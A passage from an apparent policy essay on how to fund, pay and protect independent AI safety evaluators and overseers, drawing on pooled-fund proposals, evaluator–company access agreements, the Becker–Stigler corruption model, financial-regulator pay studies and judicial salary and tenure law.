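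Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines since 1992. The agency decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a company cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. One worry is that an agency may become lenient towards an industry that provides much of its income. If lawmakers have to renew the fee every few years, for instance, the industry gets a regular chance to bargain for easier treatment. Kalkar and colleagues recommend drug-review fees as a model but present no evidence on whether the fees have made the agency more lenient. The credit-rating studies don't settle the question either, since rating agencies competed for clients and a drug regulator does not. The worry is reasonable, but a designer should not treat it as an established effect.

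Tax funding gives companies the least direct control. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reports an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far less. A company can reduce such a budget only through politics, though a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may be easy to persuade. Kalkar and colleagues would also rather charge the companies than the public, arguing that companies profit from the products and know most about the dangers, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

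Some organisations combine funding sources. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm from air pollution, gets funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. It keeps the committees that judge research projects separate from both sponsors. Two funders with opposing interests may protect an evaluator better than one well-meaning funder, because each has a reason to object if the other interferes. The institute would still have trouble if either withdrew.

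Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers an AI company's accidents loses money when an evaluator understates the risk, so it should want an accurate report. This works best for ordinary accidents, because policies normally cap the insurer's losses. Beyond the cap, a larger disaster costs the insurer nothing more, so it has little reason to pay for evidence about the most extreme harms.

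### A separate fund for verification

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a mandatory pooled fund for independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Several American states have started to write such organisations into law. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official recognition but does not require any AI company to use one. An Illinois law passed two months earlier requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them.

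The proposal divides the work between two bodies. One would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators and check the quality of their work. The other, a fund administrator with its own governance, would collect the money, assign an evaluator to each job and pay the evaluator. AI companies and evaluators would have no part in governing the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

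A single evaluation would run roughly as follows:

1. The company pays its fee in advance. The amount depends on the expected workload, including how many models it has, how much they change and how complex the assessment is.
2. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan of the tests they would run and the evidence they would need.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rules out technically inadequate bids, and only then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
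4. The company may object that the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it may not pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator reaches agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment. A favourable report earns nothing extra, and neither does a report with more faults in it.

The administrator needs to know only that the evaluator has completed each stage, so it would not see the findings and could not punish the evaluator for them. The fund would also hold a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents. Neither the companies that paid in nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

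The plan resembles the Gujarat package more closely than central payment alone would. It takes the choice of evaluator away from the company, fixes the terms of payment and provides for some rechecking, partly by random selection. It differs in having a committee, rather than a lottery, assign the work. A committee can match a biology expert to a biological risk, but companies can lobby it. The plan also has no bonus for accuracy, though careful evaluators would have a better chance of future work and poor ones could lose their licence. Omitting the bonus seems sensible while nobody can reliably score the accuracy of an AI safety judgement, but it may have mattered in Gujarat.

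Pooling works less well when few companies pay. If three companies supplied most of the money, a threat by one of them to leave the state or challenge the fee in court could frighten the administrator. Advance payment and a large reserve would help, and Kalkar and colleagues ask for both. Evaluators would also come to depend on the administrator for most of their work, so appointing and removing the administrator would need as much care as appointing and removing the evaluators. Many of the bodies the plan requires, including the administrator, do not yet exist.

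### When one client pays too much

Until such a fund exists, evaluators that charge fees can at least avoid relying on one company. Brundage and colleagues say an audit firm should have no "material" dependence on any single client. They define revenue as material when someone could reasonably see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. Other industries usually set the threshold at 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's yearly fees.

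The evaluation firm in the earlier example earns $2 million from one AI company. To keep that client below 15 per cent of its total fees, it would need to earn more than $13.3 million, and to keep it below 10 per cent it would need more than $20 million. A firm that worked only for leading AI companies and charged each the same would need at least seven clients to meet the first limit and eleven to meet the second. There may not be that many leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and say that AI might need a higher threshold, but they don't propose one. A firm could also reduce its dependence on one client by working for smaller AI companies or taking on other business.

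Anyone with the accounts can apply a test based on a percentage of fees, but it may understate the pressure. If a firm keeps only a tenth of its revenue as profit and cannot quickly cut its costs, losing a client worth 10 per cent of its fees would wipe out its profit. A designer should therefore also ask how many months the firm could keep its staff after losing its largest client. Companies controlled by the same people should count as one client.

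The test also covers only money, so it misses an evaluator's dependence on access. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but recommended none in particular because there was so little evidence about how well they work.

### How AI evaluators fund themselves

Several of the best-known evaluators avoid company fees for at least some of their work. METR says it is funded by donations and has a policy for reducing conflicts of interest and disclosing those that remain. According to its page on a donation site, it cannot accept gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Without this restriction, an engineer with $10 million of Anthropic shares could fund the people who judge Anthropic's models.

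METR's rule seems to have been looser at one time. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit is much higher than the 10 or 15 per cent that other industries allow for a single client, although many small donors are much less likely than one company to act as a unit. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

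Donations leave an evaluator dependent on whoever gives the most. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, received $22.7 million from a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. A funder like this has no model awaiting release, so it lacks the motive that makes company fees dangerous. But it may have other interests, such as investments in AI or strong views about how dangerous AI is, and it could end the funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. An evaluator can protect itself by asking for multi-year grants and by naming its donors publicly, as Epoch AI does for its larger donors on its *Support us* page.

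METR has also received access to models and free tokens from companies it assesses, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and sell the use of a model. METR uses the access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator could pay to test a public model without the company's help, but it would need that help to test an unreleased model or see how the model had been trained.

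### Access in place of fees

The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 show how an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on its goodwill. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December, reviewing how the company tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and desks.

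OpenAI keeps control of much else. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its team will examine at least one. These are often a company's newest models, and the public may learn the least about them even though warnings about them would be the most useful.

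Transluce obtained some protection in return. It has editorial control of the report, and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full version, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee.

The largest remaining pressure comes from the fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details and will probably be discussing them while Transluce is writing up the pilot. A damaging report could lose Transluce access it badly wants, just as it could lose a paid firm its next contract. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings, and it has plainly thought about the problem. Still, Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure across the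 field.

Loss of access could also affect evaluators' incomes indirectly. Donors support organisations such as METR partly because these organisations can examine things that outsiders cannot. An evaluator shut out by two or three leading companies would have less to report, and might then struggle to raise money or keep its best researchers. The formula for exposure would count this as an added chance of losing the job, even though no company had ever paid the overseer's salary.

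The four groups working with OpenAI do not all have the same relationship with it. METR can set its own priorities as it examines misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training. This seemed to Mowshowitz "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Readers who see both groups described as assessors could easily give their conclusions the same weight. It would help if every published assessment stated who chose the questions and who would use the answers.

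*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also published four areas it wanted outside assessors to study and seven principles for them, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a finding would help criminals attack a system. But it also lets the company launch a product before customers read the criticism, so an agreement should set a maximum delay that the company cannot extend alone.

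Critics have focused on the evaluators' limited access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI dismissed in October, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

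AI companies also depend on outside evaluators. A company invites them partly because people trust them more than they trust the company, and expelling one after a harsh report would itself attract attention. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This gives a company some reason to treat evaluators reasonably. But it can also narrow the scope of the next project, approve fewer interviews or take longer to answer requests, all of which would be harder for outsiders to recognise as retaliation than an expulsion.

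A pooled fund would not solve this problem unless its rules also covered access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator state what information it needs before starting, and that the body that licenses evaluators check that the request is proportionate. A company could object and offer an alternative, but an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. If important evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

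## Setting the level of pay

A common argument for generous pay is that people with good jobs won't risk losing them for a bribe. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) turns this argument into a model that gives a condition a designer can check with simple arithmetic.

### The Becker–Stigler condition

Suppose an overseer earns *w* a year, would earn *v* a year in her next best job, and has *n* years left in her post. A company offers her a favour worth *b* if she softens a finding. The favour could be cash, a consulting contract or a promise of later work. If she refuses, she earns *w × n* over the remaining years. If she accepts, she gets *b*, but there is a chance *p* that someone detects the favour and dismisses her, which would leave her earning only *v × n*. Her expected income from accepting is:

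*b + (1 − p) × w × n + p × v × n*

Refusing pays better if *w × n* is larger than this sum, which simplifies to:

**p × n × (w − v) > b**

To deter an overseer from accepting a favour from a firm, the extra pay she would lose on dismissal, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed the value of the favour. If her post pays $100,000 a year more than her next best job and she has five years left, dismissal would cost her $500,000. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, her expected loss is $100,000, so the extra pay deters favours worth less than that.

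The calculation ignores discounting, so it treats money earned in five years as worth the same as money today. It also assumes that she would keep the favour after losing her job and face no other penalty. A fine or a criminal conviction would strengthen the deterrent.

| Invented case | Extra pay per year | Years left | Chance of detection | Largest favour deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100,000 | 5 | 20% | $100,000 |
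| Twice the extra pay | $200,000 | 5 | 20% | $200,000 |
| Final year in the post | $100,000 | 1 | 20% | $20,000 |
| Favour that is hard to detect | $100,000 | 5 | 2% | $10,000 |
| Next best job pays $100,000 more | −$100,000 | 5 | 20% | None |

For AI evaluations, the chance of detection may be closer to 2 per cent, because a generous reading of an ambiguous result is hard to prove wrong. At that rate, deterring a favour worth $1 million would take $10 million a year of extra pay for five years. Raising the chance of detection to 20 per cent would cut the extra pay needed to $1 million a year. Spending on full test logs and a second team to recheck them may therefore deter more favours than spending the same amount on salaries.

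The deterrent also fades as the overseer approaches the end of her term, which is one argument for holding back part of her pay until she leaves. Becker and Stigler recognised that paying people more than they could earn elsewhere is expensive, so they proposed charging an entrance fee for the post. People would pay it because the job was worth having.

The last case in the table is a serious problem for governments. If a public tester's next best job is at an AI company that pays much more, losing her post would cost her no money. The threat of dismissal still deters misconduct if other employers would refuse to hire someone dismissed for it, but the deterrent is then the damage to her reputation, and her salary adds nothing to it.

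The condition also assumes that the overseer knows she is accepting a favour. In the experiments where agents valued a company, most seemed to believe their own biased figures. An overseer who sincerely believes a reading of the evidence that is generous to the firm has no reason to fear detection, so high pay should work better against bribery than against gradual capture.

### Who can dismiss the overseer

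In the model, accepting a favour is what puts the overseer's job at risk. Inside an AI company, an unwelcome finding is more likely to do so. If *q* is the chance that the company dismisses her for an honest but costly finding, the condition becomes:

**(p − q) × n × (w − v) > b**

Suppose an overseer would lose $500,000 of extra pay if she were dismissed. An independent body has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a favour and dismissing her, and the company has a 5 per cent chance of dismissing her for a harsh report. The extra pay then deters her from softening the report in return for favours worth up to $75,000. If the company's chance of dismissing her rises to 30 per cent, the extra pay instead gives her a $50,000 incentive to soften the report, even if nobody offers her a favour. Doubling the extra pay would double that incentive to $100,000.

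Higher pay helps only if the overseer is more likely to lose her post for doing the company a favour than for reporting a problem. This is rarely true of in-house risk staff, because the company that employs them has little reason to dismiss them for being too lenient. Their pay should be close to what other employers would offer, so that they would lose little if dismissed.

Outside evaluators can meet the test if someone other than their clients controls their right to work, as a licensing body would under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose. That body could be part of a regulator or stand alone. An evaluator that softened a report would then risk its whole business, while a harsh report would at worst annoy one company. A draft federal law of June 2026 would give most of this licensing to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced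 models.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that the better-paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment may have reported more honestly partly because they had more to lose if the regulator struck them off, though the experiment could not isolate the effect of the higher fee.

### Does higher pay reduce corruption?

The closest test of the condition comes from Buenos Aires, where the city cracked down on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996 and 1997. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies. Every hospital bought the same goods, so an unusually high price suggested a kickback or at least careless buying. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10 per cent below their level before the crackdown.

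Wages made no difference in the first phase, when officials could expect the closest auditing. In the last phase, when auditing was moderate, a wage 10 per cent higher went with prices at least 2 per cent lower. This fits the condition fairly well. Pay matters most when officials might be caught but aren't almost certain to be. If they are almost certain to be caught, even badly paid officials have reason to behave, and if nobody is checking, good pay deters nothing because there is no risk of losing it.

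The study covers one city over a short period, nobody assigned the wages at random, and prices are only an indirect sign of corruption. The more important difference for AI is that the city employed the officials and wanted its hospitals to pay less, so it had a strong reason to punish those who overpaid. An AI company has no such reason to punish an evaluator who is too lenient.

In Ghana, higher pay seems to have made police corruption worse. The government doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce the bribes that officers demanded from truck drivers, and left other officials' pay unchanged. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* uses records of bribes paid on truck journeys in West Africa to compare how the behaviour of police and of these other officials changed after the raise. The comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced both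 groups equally, such as a rise in traffic. According to the summary for the World Bank's *DIME Seminar* (2018), police put more effort into collecting bribes after the raise, took larger bribes, and collected more from drivers in total.

The condition predicts that a raise would do nothing if officers ran almost no risk of dismissal, but it doesn't explain why bribery increased. Officers may have come to see themselves as more important, or relatives and superiors may have expected a share of their new income, but these are guesses. Roadside bribery is also very different from judging a model's safety. But the result shows that a government can double salaries and get worse conduct, so a designer should not assume that a raise will at least do no harm.

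Evidence from India supports one part of the theory, that people behave more carefully when they have more to lose. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) studied a public employment scheme after the legal wage for its workers rose, which let officials steal more by overstating what they had paid out. It estimated the theft by comparing official records with its own survey of households. It found that officials held back because they expected to steal more in future and didn't want to lose the chance, which reduced the effect of the wage increase on theft by roughly 64 per cent. The fear of losing a valuable post affected these officials, but part of the post's value was the prospect of more theft. An overseer who expects years of favours from a company has a similar reason to avoid getting caught, which is different from having a reason to be honest.

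Comparisons between countries don't settle whether higher public wages reduce corruption. *Money matters*, a study of the question, describes the correlations in earlier cross-country research as weak or absent. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because richer countries can usually afford better salaries and better courts.

### US financial regulators and the civil-service scale

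The United States has long paid staff at its financial regulators more than other officials. Most federal employees are on common pay scales, but Congress let these agencies set their own because the ordinary system could make it harder to recruit and keep the staff they needed. They compete with banks and law firms for people. *Financial Regulators* (2007), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined ten of these agencies.

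Congress also worried that the agencies would outbid one another, so in a 1989 banking law it directed several of them to keep their pay comparable. Under the current wording, in Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 1833b*, each covered agency sets its own pay and benefits, reports them to the other agencies and Congress, and tries to keep them in line with the others. The agencies can still pay different amounts. They hired consultants to survey pay and adjusted their scales partly in response.

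Some agency officials told GAO that the rule probably limited movement between regulators. Between 1990 and 2006, 15,627 employees resigned or moved to another agency, and 86 per cent of them left the federal government. In any one year, only 1 to 8 per cent of those leaving went to another financial regulator. These figures can't show what would have happened under ordinary pay scales or whether better pay made anyone stricter with the banks.

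The exemption did not close the gap with industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (2014) put federal pay around 25 per cent below private pay for similar jobs in general, and more than 50 per cent below in finance.

Research on how these agencies structure pay is more informative. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz (2019) studied 1,914 enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2002 to 2017, who earned an average of $186,000 a year. He matched their salaries and grades to 3,178 cases the SEC filed in court. To measure how much a promotion was worth, he compared each lawyer's current salary with the highest salary in the next grade up, which was 23 per cent higher on average.

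Lawyers with more to gain from promotion filed more cases. In a typical year, about 35 per cent of lawyers took part in at least one case. Moving from a small promotion gap (the 10th percentile) to a large one (the 90th) raised the chance of taking part by 5 percentage points. Stronger incentives were also associated with more cases against several defendants and more allegations of fraud, so the lawyers weren't simply filing easy cases to improve their numbers. In the published version, Kalmenovitz (2021) also linked stronger incentives to tougher settlement terms.

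Among SEC lawyers in the same office and grade, those with lower salaries filed more cases, because a promotion would raise their pay by more, so the evidence doesn't show that higher salaries make regulators tougher. When the SEC changed its pay system in 2002, it rounded each salary up to the nearest step on a new scale, which gave some people arbitrarily larger raises than others. The lawyers whose raises left them with less to gain from promotion tended to do less enforcement. Kalmenovitz warns against reading too much into the main results, since the SEC didn't set salaries at random. The rounding provides a better test, but only for a small group.

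An AI institute could copy the promotion ladder, as long as its own managers decided who moved up. Deciding what to reward would be harder. An SEC case has to survive in court, but an institute that promoted testers for finding dangers might receive many exaggerated warnings.

Tying pay more closely to performance can also lead more staff to leave. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026) examined nine US financial regulators that introduced performance pay at different times between 1981 and 2006. They compared each agency mainly with others that had not yet switched, from three years before the change to three years after. Voluntary departures rose by 43 to 57 per cent of their average level. About 8 per cent of staff left in a normal year, so this meant roughly four more departures a year per hundred employees.

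After the change, staff who had given up little pay to join the government, or who had joined during a recession, were more likely to leave than those who had taken large pay cuts or joined when other jobs were plentiful. Performance pay increased output, with regulators contributing to 75 per cent more new rulemaking documents relative to the average. But it also made salaries less predictable, and many staff distrusted the new evaluations.

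The study measures departures and output, but it doesn't test whether the regulators became more lenient or whether the new rules were any good. Still, it gives an AI institute a reason to prefer steady salaries to large bonuses, especially while there is no agreed way to measure a tester's performance.

### Government and AI company salaries

Recent advertisements for AI posts at other British public bodies give a rough idea of the pay the AI Security Institute has to compete with inside the public sector.

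| Post advertised in 2026 | Salary |
|---|---|
| AI innovation director, Cabinet Office | Up to £163,000 |
| Director of an AI computing lab, ARIA (a government research agency) | £120,000 |
| Distinguished scientist, Alan Turing Institute | £96,000 to £115,000 |

The figures come from Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026), ARIA's *Scaling Inference Lab Director* and the Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*. None of these posts involves overseeing AI companies, and all three are senior, so an ordinary tester at the AI Security Institute probably earns less than the people at the top of this table. The AI Security Institute's list of vacancies, *Current openings*, gives job titles without salaries.

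AI companies pay far more. Anthropic advertises base salaries starting at $320,000 for staff software engineers, before any shares. OpenAI's British arm spent an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025, about fourteen times the top salary in the table. A few very large share awards may have raised that average, but the gap would still be wide without them.

American financial regulatory agencies are a useful comparison for CAISI, because Congress gave them unusual freedom over pay and their salaries still fell well below private ones. Chen and colleagues traced 904 regulators who had left government. Their salaries averaged about $135,000 before they left and more than $205,000 in their first private jobs, where bonuses and other pay brought the total to nearly $300,000. The private figures are partly estimated from job titles and employers, and people who leave may have better offers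 than those who stay. AI companies are probably even harder to compete with, since they can offer ordinary specialists shares worth millions, which few banks or law firms do.

Anyone designing pay for CAISI or the European Union's AI Office should compare the pay for particular technical posts with the offers the people in them could get from industry. The comparison should include pensions, tax and job security. An agency-wide average also counts lawyers and administrators, whose prospects at AI companies may be quite different.

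### Closing the gap or hiring people who accept less

The best reason to raise government salaries is to attract people who can do this work well, since they have lucrative alternatives. Better pay would also let the institutes hire people with children or debts, who can't afford a large pay cut. If only wealthy people can take these jobs, some of them will have made their money from AI shares and may still own those shares.

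Matching company pay in full is unrealistic. Raising 100 salaries at Britain's institute by £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or about 15 per cent of its £66 million budget. Raising 100 salaries from £120,000 to OpenAI's British average would cost roughly £220 million a year, more than three times that budget.

The alternative is to look for people who care enough about the work to accept less. The Becker–Stigler condition can include this motive. If a tester values public service so highly that she would need an extra $100,000 a year to leave, losing the post is equivalent to losing that sum on top of any fall in salary. Her commitment deters her from doing favours just as extra pay would, at no cost to taxpayers. The regulators who accepted large pay cuts and then stayed suggest that there are enough such people to make this approach useful.

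Officials who accept low pay may stay in the job without being strict, and nobody has shown that they judge companies more accurately. Some may accept it because they expect to make up the money at an AI company later, and an interviewer would struggle to tell them from the committed ones. Strong convictions about AI may also bias officials, whether they expect disaster or think the dangers are exaggerated. Relying on commitment alone becomes risky if the pay gap keeps growing, because even dedicated staff may leave when they want to buy a house.

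A sensible compromise is for government institutes to pay what a good specialist could earn outside the leading AI companies, for example at a university or an ordinary technology firm. This would keep the jobs open to people without private wealth and give most staff something to lose if an independent inquiry found misconduct. Offers from AI companies would still be attractive, but no plausible public salary would change that. Congress exempted the financial regulators from the ordinary pay scale, and a similar exemption could practically cover a small group of technical posts without raising pay across the whole civil service.

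## Protecting the salary and the post from retaliation

High pay can make an overseer careful, but it also gives whoever controls the pay or the post a way to punish her. Federal judges in the United States have some of the oldest protections against such punishment. They keep their posts for life unless they resign or Congress removes them for misconduct, and the Constitution bars Congress from cutting their pay while they serve.

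### Hamilton's case for pay that can rise but not fall

In *No. 79. The Judiciary Continued*, a 1788 essay urging support for the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He argued that judges who relied on occasional grants from the legislature would find it hard to rule against it. Some states had tried to prevent this by promising judges "permanent" salaries, but Hamilton thought the wording too vague, and some legislatures had found ways round it.

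Writing judges' salaries into the Constitution would not have worked, because a sum that looked extravagant in 1788 might be too small fifty years later. Congress can therefore raise judges' pay but cannot lower it for a judge already in office. The president's pay cannot change in either direction during a term. Hamilton's reason for the difference was that a salary set at the start of a four-year term will usually stay adequate until the end, while a judge may serve for decades.

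An AI overseer's term will usually be closer in length to a president's than to a judge's, so the stricter presidential rule, which bars raises as well as cuts during the term, may suit it better. A company that is free to give raises can withhold one from an evaluator who has annoyed it, or offer one just before a launch. If the contract fixes both the starting salary and a formula for yearly increases, the company has no discretion over raises.

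Hamilton thought permanence in office protected judges' independence more than fixed pay did, and he considered impeachment the only acceptable way to remove them. He also opposed New York's rule that judges retire at sixty, partly because judges who had lived on a public salary for years would by then be too old to find other work.

### What counts as a pay cut

Courts have had to decide whether the constitutional rule covers withheld raises and taxes that reduce take-home pay. A 1975 law entitled federal judges to the same cost-of-living raise each October as ordinary federal employees. Congress blocked or reduced the raise for judges and other senior officials four years in a row, and a group of judges sued. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court's ruling on each year depended on whether Congress had acted before or after that year's raise took effect.

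| Raise due | Size | When the president signed the law blocking it | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 4.8% | 1 October 1976, the day the raise began | Unlawful cut |
| October 1977 | 7.1% | 11 July 1977 | Lawful |
| October 1978 | 5.5% | 30 September 1978, the day before the raise was due | Lawful |
| October 1979 | 12.9%, including the 5.5% held over from 1978 | 12 October 1979 | Unlawful cut |

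Once a raise took effect, it became part of a judge's pay and Congress could not take it back, even if it froze other officials' pay at the same time. Until then, Congress could cancel the raise, even a day before it was due. Cancelling the 1977 raise in time was therefore allowed, although it cost a district judge, who then earned $54,500, about $3,900 a year.

Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a financial interest in the case. The justices heard it under an old principle that a judge with an interest may decide a case if nobody else can. An AI overseer's contract can avoid this problem by naming an arbitrator whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome.

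The Supreme Court considered two taxes on federal judges' salaries in *United States v. Hatter* (2001). Since 1983 judges, like most other American workers, had paid between 1.30 and 1.45 per cent of their salaries towards Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. The court allowed this tax because one that nearly everyone pays is very unlikely to be a disguised attempt to influence judges. It did not allow the tax for Social Security, the public pension scheme. About 96 per cent of existing federal employees could choose whether to join the scheme, and nearly all the rest could join at no extra cost, but judges had to join and pay about $2,000 a year. Most judges gained little, since 95 per cent already qualified for the pension through earlier jobs.

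The government argued that nobody had shown that Congress meant to punish the judges. The court rejected this argument and compared how the law treated judges and other federal employees. It also found that a later raise had not made up for the tax, because Congress had intended that raise to slow the damage from inflation. An AI overseer would benefit from a similar test. Few companies would write down that they had cut an overseer's pay because of her findings, but she might be able to show that they had cut her pay and not her colleagues'.

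Congress passed the Social Security law in 1983, the judges sued in 1989, and they did not win until 2001. They could wait that long because they kept their jobs and most of their pay throughout, but a dismissed evaluator would keep neither.

A 1989 law linked judges' raises to an official index of employment costs. The older scheme had left more to officials' judgement, and one opinion in *Beer v. United States* called it "fraught with discretion and uncertainty". According to a Justice Department brief in an earlier case, Congress cancelled the adjustments for 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1999, each time before they were due to start on 1 January. The timing test in *Will* seemed to allow this, and a federal appeals court at first agreed. The Federal Circuit reversed that position in *Beer* in 2012. The majority held that the promise in the 1989 law was enough to bring the adjustments under the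 Constitution's protection before they took effect, though two judges dissented.

A contract should set the overseer's raises by a formula that needs nobody's approval. "The salary rises each January by the official rate of wage growth" leaves much less room for argument than "The company will review the salary each year in the light of inflation".

### Canada, Europe and a mayor's court in Ohio

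In the 1990s several Canadian provinces cut their judges' salaries along with other public pay to save money. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in the Provincial Judges Reference that a government may raise, freeze or cut judges' pay only after an independent commission has considered the matter. The government may reject the commission's advice if it gives reasons, which judges can challenge in court. No change may take salaries below the minimum that judicial independence requires. Judges may not bargain with governments over their pay, because governments often appear before them as parties.

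This model handles inflation better than the American one, since a commission has to meet every few years even if nobody proposes a change. It is weaker against a determined government. In 2005 the same court said that judges should review a government's reasons with deference. If the reasons were inadequate, courts would usually make the government reconsider instead of setting the salary themselves.

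The Court of Justice of the European Union also accepts some cuts. In 2018 it found that a temporary pay cut for Portuguese judges did not violate judicial independence, because the cut also applied to many other public employees and was part of an effort to reduce the budget deficit. In 2025, in cases from Poland and Lithuania, it set out more detailed conditions. The law must determine judges' pay in an objective, foreseeable and transparent way. A government may depart from the usual rules for a reason such as balancing the budget, but the departure must be necessary, proportionate and normally temporary, and must not specifically target judges.

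An AI company in financial trouble could face the same choice between sparing its overseers from pay cuts and treating all staff alike. The American rule would spare them, which costs little when they are few. Exempting 50 overseers earning $400,000 each from a 10 per cent cut would cost $2 million a year. The European rule seems fairer to other staff, but someone would have to decide whether each cut was necessary, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

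A judge with a steady salary may still have other income that depends on the verdict. A village mayor in Ohio who tried alcohol cases received $12 for convicting one man and would have received nothing for acquitting him. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction without requiring proof that the mayor had been biased. In 1972 it applied the principle to another Ohio mayor, who kept none of the fines but whose village relied on them for much of its income. An AI regulator that covered its running costs from the penalties it imposed would have the same conflict of interest, even if every inspector earned a flat salary.

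### Separating pay from tenure

American federal judges have both a protected salary and a protected post, so their behaviour alone can't show which of the two makes them independent. Studies of pay levels have mostly found small effects. In *Should We Pay Federal Circuit Judges More?* (2008), Baker compared appeals judges who had given up much more private income with those who had given up less, and found little difference in their work. In *Are Judges Overpaid?* (2009), Choi, Gulati and Posner studied the highest state courts and found little evidence that higher salaries improved judges' performance.

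Neither study tests what would happen if Congress could cut the salary of a judge who had ruled against it. A judge may work much the same way on $200,000 as on $250,000 and still give in to a threat to take $50,000 away. The results are a reason to doubt that generous pay alone makes judges independent, but they aren't evidence against protecting a salary once it is set.

The evidence on tenure is more direct. Trial judges in Pennsylvania serve ten-year terms, after which voters decide whether to keep them. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Huber and Gordon analysed more than 22,000 criminal cases from the 1990s and found that judges gave longer sentences as their own elections approached. A judge's salary does not depend on how near the election is, so pay is an unlikely explanation. Elections are supposed to make judges respond to voters, so some people may welcome this effect.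 But an AI overseer whose reappointment depended on the company would have a reason to respond to the company.

The exposure formula also shows why a salary guarantee is not enough. In the invented example, an added chance of 15 percentage points of losing $800,000 through dismissal cost the evaluator an expected $120,000. A promise never to cut her salary would not reduce that loss, because the promise ends when the job does. A tenure rule that lowered the added chance of dismissal to 3 percentage points would reduce the loss to $24,000. Tenure alone is not enough either, since the company could keep her in the post and pay her almost nothing.

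Strong tenure can also protect overseers who deserve to lose their jobs. The overseer with $500,000 of extra pay at stake had a $50,000 incentive to soften a harsh report. Requiring an outsider's consent to any dismissal might lower her chance of dismissal for the report from 30 to 2 per cent. Because the requirement makes all dismissals harder, it might also lower her chance of losing the post over a favour from 20 to 15 per cent. She would then have a $65,000 incentive to be honest. If it became practically impossible to remove her on any grounds, the fear of losing her pay would have no effect on her.

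### Pressure that a fixed salary leaves in place

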